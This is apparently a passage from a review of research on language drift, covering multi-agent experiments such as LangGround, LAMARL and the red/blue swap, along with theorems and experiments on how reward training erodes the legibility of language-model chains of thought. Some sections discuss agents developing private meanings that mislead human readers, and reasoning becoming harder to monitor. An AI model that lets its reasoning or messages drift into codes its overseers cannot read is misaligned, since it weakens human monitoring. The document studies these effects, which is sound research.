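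The developers measured readability by comparing the agents' messages with what GPT-4 wrote in the same situations. Cosine similarity was about 0.8. BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, was between 0.42 and 0.52. No people read the messages. GPT-4 also played the unfamiliar partner, in teams with two trained agents. The table gives the average number of steps these teams needed over 24 games, so lower is better.

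| GPT-4's two teammates | Hunting, can see nearby squares | Hunting, can see only their own square | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Agents trained by the method of Lin and colleagues | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Agents that do not communicate | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Teams with LangGround agents were faster than teams with a private code in both hunting games, and slower in bomb disposal. The results varied so much from game to game that none of these three differences is much more than one and a half standard errors. The evidence that English-like vectors help a newcomer is weak, at least when compared with agents that are already good at the task.

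When the developers gave the language penalty too little weight, the messages stopped matching English, and when they gave it too much, the agents failed to learn the task. Human meanings carried over only partly to situations for which the agents had no English examples. Similarity in those situations was 0.67 when the developers supplied examples for 75% of all situations, and 0.19 when they supplied them for 25%.

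Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, built on LangGround and addressed its most obvious drawback, the size of its messages. A list of 256 numbers takes 8,192 bits, while their agents send 32 bits at a time. They kept the objective that pulls messages towards GPT-4's sentences and added two more. One makes messages reconstructible, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, and the other makes different agents send similar messages about the same state. They report cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.87 and BLEU scores of 0.51 to 0.65, higher than LangGround's on every task. Their LangGround figures match the ones its developers published, except that the results for the two hunting games are swapped. With the original order restored, the lead in BLEU is 0.20 in one hunting game and only 0.02 in the other. Like LangGround's, their readability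 test compares the agents' messages with a language model's sentences.

### Teaching agents to describe what they see

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) removed the lookup in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents, called LAMARL agents, send actual words. The training has four parts that run at the same time.

1. The researchers wrote a describer, a set of rules that turns anything an agent can see into a short description such as "Prey North". Each task has its own vocabulary of between six and eleven words.
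2. Each agent learns to produce the describer's words from its own view. This is the captioning loss, −Σ log p, where p is the probability the agent gives to each correct next word. A word to which the agent gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.3.
3. Each agent learns to understand descriptions through a contrastive loss. One network turns views into vectors and another does the same for descriptions. Training pushes the vectors of a matching view and description together and moves mismatched ones apart.
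4. Each agent learns to act by ordinary reinforcement learning, using what it sees and the messages it receives.

The four parts produce losses of very different sizes, so the researchers divide each loss by its own value at the previous training step, which keeps every term near 1. They don't discuss how this affects readability. If the captioning loss falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the agents get better at describing, its weight rises from 2 to 100. An agent that has almost mastered the human words is therefore under as much pressure to use them correctly as a beginner, and even a small departure from them adds a lot to the total loss.

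Toquebiau and colleagues tested LAMARL on five tasks: two versions of predator and prey, a foraging game in which some resources need two or three agents to collect them, a search for two landmarks of the same colour, and a game in which each agent knows only its partner's destination. They trained each method seven times on each task. LAMARL agents performed best by the end of training on all five tasks and learned fastest on three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. The comparison agents, which developed their own codes, sent two or four decimal numbers per message.

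This is a weaker answer than it seems to the objection that human language makes agents inefficient, because the language is hardly English. The researchers chose its few words to cover exactly what mattered for the task. The advantage also doesn't come from the words being human. The agents learned the vocabulary from scratch, so if the describer had said "zop" wherever it said "North", training would have gone the same way and the messages would have been just as short. Toquebiau and colleagues also trained agents on the descriptions but gave them no way to send messages. These agents still did better than silent agents without language training, so some of the benefit comes from learning to notice what the describer mentions.

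People can read a word like "North" but not one like "zop". The evidence on whether the agents' language is readable in this sense comes from four tests, none of which involved human participants.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the agents' messages with the describer's, which are correct by definition. Teams did about equally well with either set of messages, so the agents' own must have been accurate enough for the task. However, comparing each message with the describer's output would directly measure how accurately the agents used words in their prior meanings.

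A second test examined the vectors from which the speaker generates messages. The researchers labelled each vector with the right description and calculated a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when vectors with the same label form tight, separate clusters and is near 0 when the clusters overlap. LAMARL scored 0.59, and a baseline modelled on LangGround scored 0.06. LAMARL's vectors also formed a rough map, with "South East" between "South" and "East". But these vectors feed a network meant to output those same labels, so they almost have to be separable. The baseline was also a reduced version of LangGround that sent four numbers instead of 256. The gap is some evidence that producing words organises an agent's representations better than pulling them towards sentence vectors does, but it is little evidence of what a person would understand.

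The third test mixed agents from different training runs. Teams of four ranged from agents that had all trained together to agents from four separate runs, and each combination played 25,000 games. Agents that had developed their own codes and LangGround-style agents both did worse the more mixed the team was. The success rate of LAMARL teams fell only slightly and was the highest in every combination. Every LAMARL run used the same describer, so every run learned the same code. Reward alone does not produce this result in the five-state game, where separate runs can settle on any of 120 codes. This test is the most relevant of the four because a person who knows the words is in a similar position to an agent from another run.

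Finally, Toquebiau and colleagues acted as a human speaker by putting agents in an empty grid and inserting messages that reported prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents became more likely to move in the direction indicated, although the effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to go left. The agents therefore respond sensibly to words a person might send, but the experiment does not show that a person would correctly interpret the agents' own messages. That is harder because the agents choose when to speak and what to leave out.

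A more important limit for the question of copying is that both language objectives stayed at full weight until the end of training. The results therefore don't show whether LAMARL agents would have kept their words if the describer had stopped giving descriptions. Agents in other experiments did change their language once supervision stopped.

### Whether the human examples should come first

If agents need both human examples and practice with each other, the order might matter. Researchers could let a code emerge from reward and then translate it into human language, or they could teach the human language first. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared the two orders in two games. In one, the speaker described one of a million possible objects in six words, and the researchers invented the target language.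 In the other, the listener used an English caption to find an image among ten. The researchers scored each trained listener on how well it did with a speaker of the target language on new objects or images. This measure is useful because a listener that has drifted with its partner will score poorly.

Teaching agents the human language before they practised together worked better in both games. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons, one of which they illustrate with a small game of ten meanings and ten words, where human-style examples covered only some of the words. Agents that started with the examples and then practised together kept those words and gave each remaining word a meaning of its own. Agents that practised first already had a complete code when they saw the examples, which corrected some words without adjusting the rest.

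In the five-state game, suppose a listener has learned from practice that "fire" means water and "water" means snake. If an example then teaches it that "water" means water, it has two words for water and none for snake, so the code no longer works even between agents.

Starting with examples avoids this muddle but doesn't guarantee a readable code. Practice only requires the untaught words to have different meanings, not their English ones. If agents learn k of n words from examples and settle the rest at random, a person who reads every word as English will understand (k + 1)/n of the messages on average, provided at least one word was left untaught. With three of five words taught, that is 80%. Half the time, the remaining two words get their English meanings and the reader understands everything. Otherwise the two meanings are swapped, and the reader has the problem described earlier,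 with 60% accuracy and two words that always mislead.

Training an agent on languages with exactly the right structure is a poor substitute for early examples of the target language, and leaves nearly all the work of learning the words still to do. Lowe and colleagues wrote artificial languages that were identical to the target except for shuffled words and word order, and trained an agent on 50 of them before showing it the target. It needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent built from 50 teams that had seen examples from the start.

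In the image game, however, teaching agents English first and then leaving them to practise worked much worse than repeatedly returning to the captions. A spell of practice usually lowered the listener's accuracy with English captions, and the next spell of supervised training raised it again, often to a new high. Preventing the speaker from changing during practice helped slightly. Practice therefore eroded the human meanings in the short run, but alternating it with supervised training still beat training on captions alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Practice seems to help agents generalise from the captions, as long as they keep training on the captions too.

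Agents that started from 10,000 captions were significantly better with English than agents that started from 1,000. Tests among agents alone would not have revealed this difference, because both groups did well with unfamiliar agents from the same population.

### Learning the code a group already uses

In all these experiments the designers decide which language to teach. Other researchers have studied how an agent can learn the convention its future partners follow from a record of their behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the example of cars that learn to avoid each other in simulation but drive on the wrong side of the road for the country they are sent to. They propose combining practice with a few recorded actions of the group. These records are too few for the agent to learn by imitation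 alone, but they may be enough to distinguish the group's convention from the alternatives.

They prove a version of this for a simple kind of learning in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other. Before learning starts, the method overwrites the players' policies with the recorded actions in the situations where those actions occurred. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that convention. The theorem states that adding records never shrinks the basin of the group's convention and that at least one possible record enlarges it. It holds for games in which a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it.

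This is the closest the supervised literature comes to an argument for copying, because the records affect only where learning starts. After that, the game's incentives guide learning. For example, if a listener already goes to water on hearing "water", a speaker has a reason to say it. The theorem does not specify how much larger the basin becomes, and it assumes that the game stays the same.

When Lerer and Peysakhovich moved on to neural networks, they trained the agent to imitate the records throughout, while it also learned from reward. This greatly raised the chance that the agent would fit in with its new group in a traffic game, a game that combined movement with communication, and a game of risky coordination. In the last of these, it found a convention that practice alone almost never reaches. They note that a permanent imitation term could in theory create conventions the game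 would not support, and that fading the term out could avoid this. They kept it fixed and saw no such problem. Their experiments therefore support continued imitation, while their theorem is about imitation before practice begins. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) repeats the theoretical point that starting from such data can only make the wanted convention more likely. Such a start may still not be enough, as it was not for Lowe and colleagues' listeners, which learned first from captions and then only from practice.

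In *Learning Translations* (2024), Cope and McBurney study Cope's proposed newcomer, which learns a community's language from records. They call its task the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem. The newcomer can either imitate the records or first develop its own code through practice and then learn to translate between that code and the community's. Translation worked well when data were scarce, including when the newcomer had to communicate with a human user, and it handled records that covered only part of the environment better than imitation did. Imitation was brittle, though it may improve with large amounts of data.

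This seems to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who found that developing a private code first wasted examples. Their agents probably had to overwrite the private code with the human one, and remnants of the private code interfered. An agent with a translator can keep its code and learn only how the two correspond. Translation is also a different way to make agents readable, because they can use any code while people read the translation. People then depend on the translator, and a fluent mistranslation is as hard to spot as LangGround's errors about the prey's location.

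### How supervision differs from a signal to copy

A small extension of the five-state game shows why continued supervision is the stronger intervention. Suppose each code's total score is R + λA, where R is the task reward, A is the prior-meaning accuracy and λ is the weight on human examples. When all 120 codes earn the same reward, English has the highest total for any λ above zero. Now suppose that swapping two words lets the agents work faster and raises their reward by 0.05. The swap also reduces A from 1 to 0.6, which lowers the total by 0.4λ. English still scores higher than the swapped code if λ is more than 0.125, but the swapped code scores higher if λ is zero.

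A signal that agents can copy acts through the reward term of this sum. It makes English easier to find, and if the source keeps sending, listeners have a reason to keep responding to it. But the speaker can still switch to other signals when they earn more reward, as Cope and McBurney's agents partly did once they had spare ones. Supervision penalizes the speaker for every departure from English, regardless of how its partner interprets the message.

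These methods require somebody to know the right words in advance. Toquebiau and colleagues had to decide what was worth mentioning in each task and write rules for it. LangGround needs recorded messages from players (language models, rule-based agents or people) who already communicate well on the task. Agents trained this way have no human word for anything the examples leave out, which may include the discoveries people would most like to read about. Copying would need only existing signals, rather than a describer for every situation.

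One of LAMARL's control conditions came close to testing copying with human words. Toquebiau and colleagues gave some agents the describer's messages but no language training, so these agents had to learn from reward what "Prey North" meant, much as a listener in the gridworld learns what a resource's sound means. These agents did worse than agents with language training. However, the describer sent all the messages, so the agents never had the chance to keep or change its words in messages of their own.

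## Experiments that start from human language and then reward only success

In LAMARL, every departure from the agents' human words added to the loss until the last step of training. Other researchers have taught agents a whole human language first and then trained them mainly or only on success at a task. During this later training, the agents' language can move away from human usage in form, meaning or both, which is called language drift.

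### Early experiments with bargaining, translation and pictures

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. The agents then practised bargaining for points. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers stopped updating one and trained the other on a batch of human examples after every four reward updates.

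Some divergence remained, as the learning agent's perplexity on human messages (roughly, the number of words it was choosing between at each step) rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Reward training raised the agent's average score against the frozen agent from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

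Translation makes drift easier to measure. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela had one agent translate French captions into English and a second agent translate that English into German. Both agents had already been trained to translate, and the reward depended only on the German. Reward training raised the BLEU score of the German from 16.30 to 24.51 out of 100 but lowered that of the English from 27.18 to 12.38. In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" 15 times across 35 captions that should have said "child". The second agent had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for child.

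The researchers then added a reward for fluent English, which they measured with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The English score recovered to 21.63, but most of the improvement was in grammar. In tests on transcripts of talks, when the correct English translation contained a determiner such as "the", the agent now produced it 72% of the time, up from 57%. The figure for nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and the figure for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In one of the photograph captions, the agent described an old man in a black jacket without mentioning the jacket's color.

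Adding a reward for English that a separate model could match to the right photograph raised the English score to 23.65. In the talks, the agent now got 43% of nouns and 33% of adjectives right. Lee and colleagues found no more substitutions like "punk" in the captions. The gain of two BLEU points is small for an experiment with three runs per method, but the results for nouns and adjectives suggest that the photographs helped preserve meaning. They did much less to preserve form, since the English scored only 14.20 with the photograph reward and no fluency reward.

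Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, applied an iterative method to the same translation game but added no reward for the English.

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher on task reward for 4,000 steps, during which its English begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher translate some French sentences, and train the student to imitate the results for only 200 steps.
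4. Let the German translator adjust to the student for 300 steps, then start again.

The imitation phase is deliberately short because a student with little time to learn should pick up the teacher's regular habits more easily than its one-off inventions. In most rounds, the student's English was indeed more natural than its teacher's. With reward alone, the English score fell from 29.39 to 14.5 (the paper's text gives a smaller drop of 10.2 points). With the loop, it ended at 29.4, and the German score was slightly higher than with reward alone, at 28.29 compared with 27.11.

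The loop preserved the agents' English only while it was running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with reward alone, the English deteriorated sharply each time. Agents that had kept their English for 60,000 steps were no more likely to keep it afterwards than those switched earlier. This is strong evidence that starting from human language isn't enough to preserve it, at least when the agents still have a lot to gain from changing it. These agents did, because they had learned to translate using transcripts of talks and now had to translate captions.

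A simpler game in the same study had a different result. Agents had to describe objects with five properties, using a fixed word for each possible value. The researchers taught them the words with only ten example objects out of 3,125, which left the agents about 65% accurate. Reward training then produced drift, and in one case a wrong word gradually replaced the right one. The researchers used so few examples because agents that saw more solved the whole game in the taught language, which left no drift to study. This fits Huttegger's result that agents have a reason to keep a code that already works perfectly.

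Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to caption cartoon scenes, then rewarded it for helping a listener choose between two similar scenes. Before reward training, the listening agent used the captions to pick the right scene 77% of the time, and people did so 78% of the time. Reward training raised the agent's accuracy to 82% but lowered people's to 62%. A speaker trained by reward alone, without any captions, reached 98% with its partner and 50% with people, which is chance.

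Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is the loss of grammar, as when a speaker produced "it is camping camping". Semantic drift is a change in what words literally describe, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the partner understands a message differently than a person would.

To test whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other two kinds, they had the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was grammatical and true. When reward affected only this choice, people found the right scene 92% of the time and the listening agent 88%. When reward also changed how both agents processed images, the listening agent's accuracy rose to 96% and people's accuracy fell to 88%.

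In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. The agents might have been using the sentence to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target was the darker picture. People still understood most messages, but the experiment shows that agents can develop private meanings even while copying human sentences word for word.

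### Swapping red and blue

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) gives a small example that shows why fluency and reward are not enough. A speaker sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener presses a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square.

In the English code, the speaker says "push red" when it sees a triangle, and the listener presses red. In the swapped code, the speaker says "push blue" instead, and the listener still presses red. Both codes always earn the full reward.

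Now suppose a language model scores the messages for fluency and gives "push red" a probability of 2% and "push blue" 1%. The agents send each message half the time in either code, so both codes have an average log-probability of (ln 0.02 + ln 0.01)/2 = −4.26.

| | English code | Swapped code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 |
| Fluency (average log-probability) | −4.26 | −4.26 |
| Prior-meaning accuracy | 100% | 0% |

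If triangles were more common than squares, the code that assigned the more common phrase to triangles would get the higher fluency score, whether or not it was the English code.

Jacob and colleagues worked out when agents end up with the swapped code. Let s be the probability that the speaker uses the English message, and l the probability that the listener responds to a message in its English sense. The expected reward is

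½sl + ½(1 − s)(1 − l).

If both agents make small adjustments that increase this reward, s changes at the rate l − ½ and l at the rate s − ½, so each agent moves towards what its partner is already doing. The agents converge on the swapped code whenever s + l starts below 1 (their Proposition 1). A listener that understands English 70% of the time will therefore unlearn it if trained with a speaker that uses the right phrase only 20% of the time.

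The result is encouraging for copying. A speaker that has learned nothing sends each message at random, so s is 0.5, and any listener that leans even slightly towards English brings the sum above 1. In this game, a listener that has learned from an outside source would pull a new speaker towards that source's code, but there is a danger that this will fail if the speaker already has habits of its own.

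Training on several tasks can also help. Suppose the same listener also works with a second speaker, in a version of the game where the triangle needs blue and the square needs red. If both speakers start with the same habits, their influences on the listener initially cancel out, and the listener's bias towards English decides which way each speaker moves. By Proposition 2, a listener that starts above 50% never ends up with the swapped code, whatever the speakers' shared starting point. Both propositions assume simple agents, each described by a single number.

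The researchers tested the idea in a strategy game with two neural networks, one issuing instructions and the other controlling an army. Both first learned from recordings of human pairs. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human instructions, so the form of its messages could not drift. Reward training on the original game raised the win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the trained army controller won 48.4% of games when instructed by a network that had learned only from people. A controller trained on three versions of the game won 60.7% of games with that instructor.

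The multitask controller also followed instructions more literally. For each unit type, the researchers calculated the probability that a controller would build a different unit from the one named, then added up these probabilities. The total was 1.98 for the multitask controller and 2.98 for the other. Controllers were especially likely to build the wrong unit when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game, so a controller that built them instead tended to win more.

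### Measuring the distance from human language

Many current language models write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In training with verifiable rewards, the model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and nobody scores the chain of thought. The model is both speaker and listener, since it writes the text and then uses it to reach the answer. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), prompted by illegible reasoning in released models, analysed how far this training lets the text depart from human language.

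They define drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D<sub>KL</sub>(P ‖ π) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w)/π(w)].

Here P(w) is the probability that a person would write w, and π(w) is the probability that the model would. The sum is zero if the two always agree. It is large if the model rarely writes things that people often write, and infinite if there is something people sometimes write and the model never does. Drift is the average of this quantity over prompts x:

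LD(π) = E<sub>x∼P</sub> [D<sub>KL</sub>(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))].

For each prompt, the two distributions cover every combination of a chain of thought z and an answer y.

This measure registers the red and blue swap because it compares the agent's messages with what people would say in each situation. Suppose a person who sees a triangle says "push red" 99% of the time and "push blue" by mistake 1% of the time, with the same error rate for squares. An agent with the swapped code has these figures reversed. Its drift is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.50. Comparing only the overall frequencies of the two messages would give a divergence of zero.

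However, the measure doesn't track readability closely. Suppose people are equally likely to say "push red" and "press the red one". An agent that says "push red" 99.9% of the time and the other phrase the rest of the time has a drift of 2.76, although everyone would understand it. An agent that uses each phrase a quarter of the time and talks gibberish the other half has a drift of only 0.69. The KL divergence in this direction penalises a model for leaving out things people say, but does little to penalise it for adding things they would never say.

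The opposite direction, D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ P), would heavily penalise the gibberish. Lu and colleagues show that minimising the divergence from human language to the model amounts to the familiar remedy of continued training on human examples, while minimising the opposite direction amounts to another familiar remedy, a fluency reward plus a bonus for varied output. In the translation game, the fluency reward and bonus together did worse than no remedy at all, which the researchers attribute mainly to the bonus.

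### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as a series of models in which each is at least as good as the one before. "Good" means having a high expected reward R(π) in reward training, and assigning high probability to the examples in supervised training. They assume that people and the starting models give every possible text a nonzero probability. They prove three theorems.

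- **Theorem 1: reward training sets no limit on drift.** Over all possible reward-training runs from a given starting model, sup LD(π<sub>n</sub>) = ∞.
- **Theorem 2: supervised training does set a limit.** For a given starting model and source of examples there is a finite number γ such that sup LD(π<sub>n</sub>) ≤ γ.
- **Theorem 3: any limit on drift also limits reward.** For every ε ≥ 0 there is some δ > ε such that the highest R(π) among models with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R(π) among models with LD(π) ≤ ε.

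The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a model that responds to each prompt with the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. It then mixes increasing proportions of this model into the starting one. The reward never falls below its starting level, because the answers are at least as good, but the probability of everything people normally write shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

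This shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that drift happens, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. They also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

"Unlimited" drift also doesn't require the text to become strange. The drift becomes infinite because the model settles on a single text for each prompt. If the proof used the chain of thought people would be most likely to write, every other human text would still become vanishingly rare and the drift would still be infinite. A model that always gave the same clear textbook explanation would meet the definition. But the reward depends on the answer alone, so, as with the symmetry of the 120 codes, it cannot favour readable working over unreadable working that leads to the same answer.

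Theorem 2 holds because the examples stay the same, so their distance from human language is fixed. By this measure of training, the model's distance from the examples also cannot exceed its starting value. But γ depends on the examples and may be large. Supervised training on examples with red and blue swapped would teach the model to swap them. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run can also drift further than a particular reward-trained one.

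Theorem 3 is the most consequential because they take it to suggest that people can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The argument starts from the best possible model, which always gives the most probable correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model never writes some things that people do, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within any drift limit raises the reward. Since no model within the limit can earn a higher reward than the original, the mixture must exceed the limit.

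Nothing in this argument requires the wording to change. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, whatever working they write down. A model produces the same working in the same proportions but is more reliable about the final answer. Its drift rises with its accuracy:

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift would keep growing forever, although someone reading the chain of thought would see no difference. The theorem would fail if one measured drift only in the chain of thought, because a model could match the human distribution of chains of thought exactly and still give the right answer every time.

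Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that changing the answers while keeping the text is still drift. Their example is a problem so hard that people usually get it wrong. If a model wrote what people write and then gave the correct answer, it would be following incorrect reasoning with a correct conclusion, so the text would no longer mean what it used to mean.

The reply is right about a model that keeps good and bad working in the same proportions as people do. But a model can also improve by writing good working more often. Suppose one person in a hundred solves a hard problem, with a proof in ordinary English, and the rest make a mistake. A model that writes the correct proof 99% of the time has a drift of 4.50, the same as the agent that swapped red and blue. Yet every reader can follow the proof, while the swapped colors mislead every reader. Theorem 3 therefore shows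 that a model can't achieve the highest reward while behaving like people, mistakes included, but it doesn't show that the model has to become harder to read.

The theorem also does not establish how much drift is needed for a useful gain in reward. Sullivan and Koller say that this probably depends on the task and that very little may be enough in some cases. They have not yet run an experiment on Theorem 3 but plan to add one.

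The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a model's language readable reduces its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a released model in which a penalty for mixing languages reduced performance. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning consistently in the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. An extra reward for consistency fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. In the translation game, the score for the German rose from 24.51 to 27.87 when Lee and colleagues added rewards for fluency and for matching the photographs. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best reward any model could achieve. Real training usually stops well short of that, and a constraint may help it find better solutions.

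### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller also compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. In each run, a model learned either from worked solutions or from reward for correct answers. They did five runs of each kind per model, 30 in total.

The researchers measured legibility as a substitute for the drift itself, which they couldn't calculate because nobody knows the full distribution of human language. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. They gave the fragments, without the problem, to three other small language models, which predicted the original model's answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The researchers then subtracted the supervised models'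 scores from the reward-trained models' scores at each point and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means that the reward-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow.

| Readers | Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three other models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same model | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
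| Other runs of the same model | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Reward training made Llama and Gemma less legible than supervised training did, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The supervised versions of Llama and Gemma also solved more problems, which might explain why they were easier to follow. The rows for similar accuracy control for this difference.

The last two rows show how well separate runs of the same model could read each other. Reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were less legible to one another than supervised runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, as one would expect if many codes earn the same reward. The supervised runs had all learned from the same worked solutions, much as every LAMARL run learned from the same describer.

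Their explanation for Qwen is that it had little to learn. Before training, all three models tended to carry on after answering and invent further problems, so their last answer was often to the wrong question. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases and its last in another 20%. Training raised its score to 79%, and it could make most of that gain just by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with combined scores of 8% and 3% and had to find new ways to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of finding new ways to solve problems.

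The hypothesis is plausible, and it fits the simple game in which agents that already knew enough words didn't drift. But it rests on one model, Qwen, that behaved differently from two others, and Qwen was also larger and far more accurate. A better test would train the same model on a familiar task and a new one.

The comparison also has no scores for the models before training. Supervised training on clear solutions may have made Llama and Gemma easier to follow, in which case the gap would exist even if reward training had changed nothing. The readers also saw at most 90% of the text, so a chain of thought whose key calculation came late would score badly even if it was clear.

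No people took part, and small language models may struggle with text that a person would find easy. The sample solutions from the reward-trained models are clumsy but mostly understandable. In one, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards, but most readers would see what was meant. In another, "the cost of the dog" refers to the cost of grooming it, a small semantic drift that could mislead someone who hadn't seen the problem. Sullivan and Koller note that neither model's text became as illegible as that of some much larger models.

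### Which constraints protect form and which protect meaning

The red and blue swap is a useful test for any remedy, because a remedy can protect meaning only if the agents lose something by making the swap.

They lose nothing under a fluency reward, as the calculation showed, or under a reward for staying in one language, because both rewards depend only on the text. A reward for matching text to photographs does penalise the swap, because "blue" no longer fits a picture of something red. But it can't penalise swaps of words for things that pictures don't show, such as intentions or reasons.

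A fixed partner that has learned the human language also penalises the swap, because it will press the wrong button. Lazaridou and colleagues replaced a listener that learned alongside the speaker with a fixed one trained on human captions. Human accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for a speaker whose reward training included a penalty for unusual language, and from 81% to 86% for one that learned to choose among ready-made captions. It fell from 71% to 68% for a third kind of speaker.

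*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to chains of thought. A weaker model that doesn't learn can take over the writing at any word boundary, so the stronger model gets more reward if the weaker one can continue from its text. The stronger model's choice of words stayed closer to the weaker model's than under ordinary reward training. The method should also protect meaning, but word frequencies can't confirm this. If the stronger model used "red" to mean something else, a partner that took the word in its usual sense would continue wrongly.

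Continued training on human examples penalises the swap directly, but may not work indefinitely. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained on both examples and reward in the translation game kept their English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. Giving the examples more weight only delayed the collapse. The collapse came just as the examples and the reward began to push the agents in opposite directions, possibly because the examples came from talks and the task used captions. Combining the examples with the teacher–student loop prevented it.

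| Constraint | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for fluency or for staying in one language | Protected | Not protected |
| Choice among true human sentences | Protected | Literal meaning protected, private additions possible |
| Reward for matching photographs | Little protection | Protected for visible things |
| Fixed partner that knows the language | Some protection | Protected where the partner has to act on it |
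| Several tasks with a shared listener | Not tested | Some protection |
| Teacher–student loop | Protected while it runs | Largely protected while it runs |
| Continued human examples | Protected until a late collapse | Protected until a late collapse |

None of these experiments included an outside source that kept using words in their human sense, like the resources that keep signalling in the gridworld. Such a source would work much like a fixed partner, but only for the words it kept using.

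## What is seen in language models in use

Language models are trained in the same two stages as the agents in the drift experiments, imitation and then reward, on a much larger scale. Their language starts out readable, so observers can see whether it stays that way. However, every widely used model has learned from human text, so there is no control group to show how much less readable their language would be without that training.

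The evidence here covers chains of thought, which a model writes for itself, and messages to other agents, which a separate reader has to understand, though that reader is often a copy of the writer. The evidence on chains of thought comes mostly from experiments, and that on messages comes mainly from a single incident.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both started from a model that had learned from text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. DeepSeek then trained the first, R1-Zero, only by rewarding it for correct answers to maths, coding and logic problems, and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on a maths competition for high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched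 between English and Chinese.

The training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps over 10,400 steps of training. The penalty could slow drift, but it did little to limit how far the model moved in total.

Language mixing is a fairly mild problem for readers. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages, so it is unclear how far mixing them counts as drift. A speaker in the five-state game who used both "water" and its Chinese equivalent for water would not change either word's meaning. Anyone who knew both languages would understand every message. Someone who knew only English would not understand the Chinese words, but would notice them and could look them up.

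The researchers wanted the second model, R1, to reason in a way that users would find more natural, so they trained it on thousands of readable examples before any reward training. To make these examples, they had R1-Zero produce several solutions to each problem and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

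During reward training, R1 also earned a reward equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language. If that language was English, a chain of thought with 80 English words out of 100 would earn 0.8.

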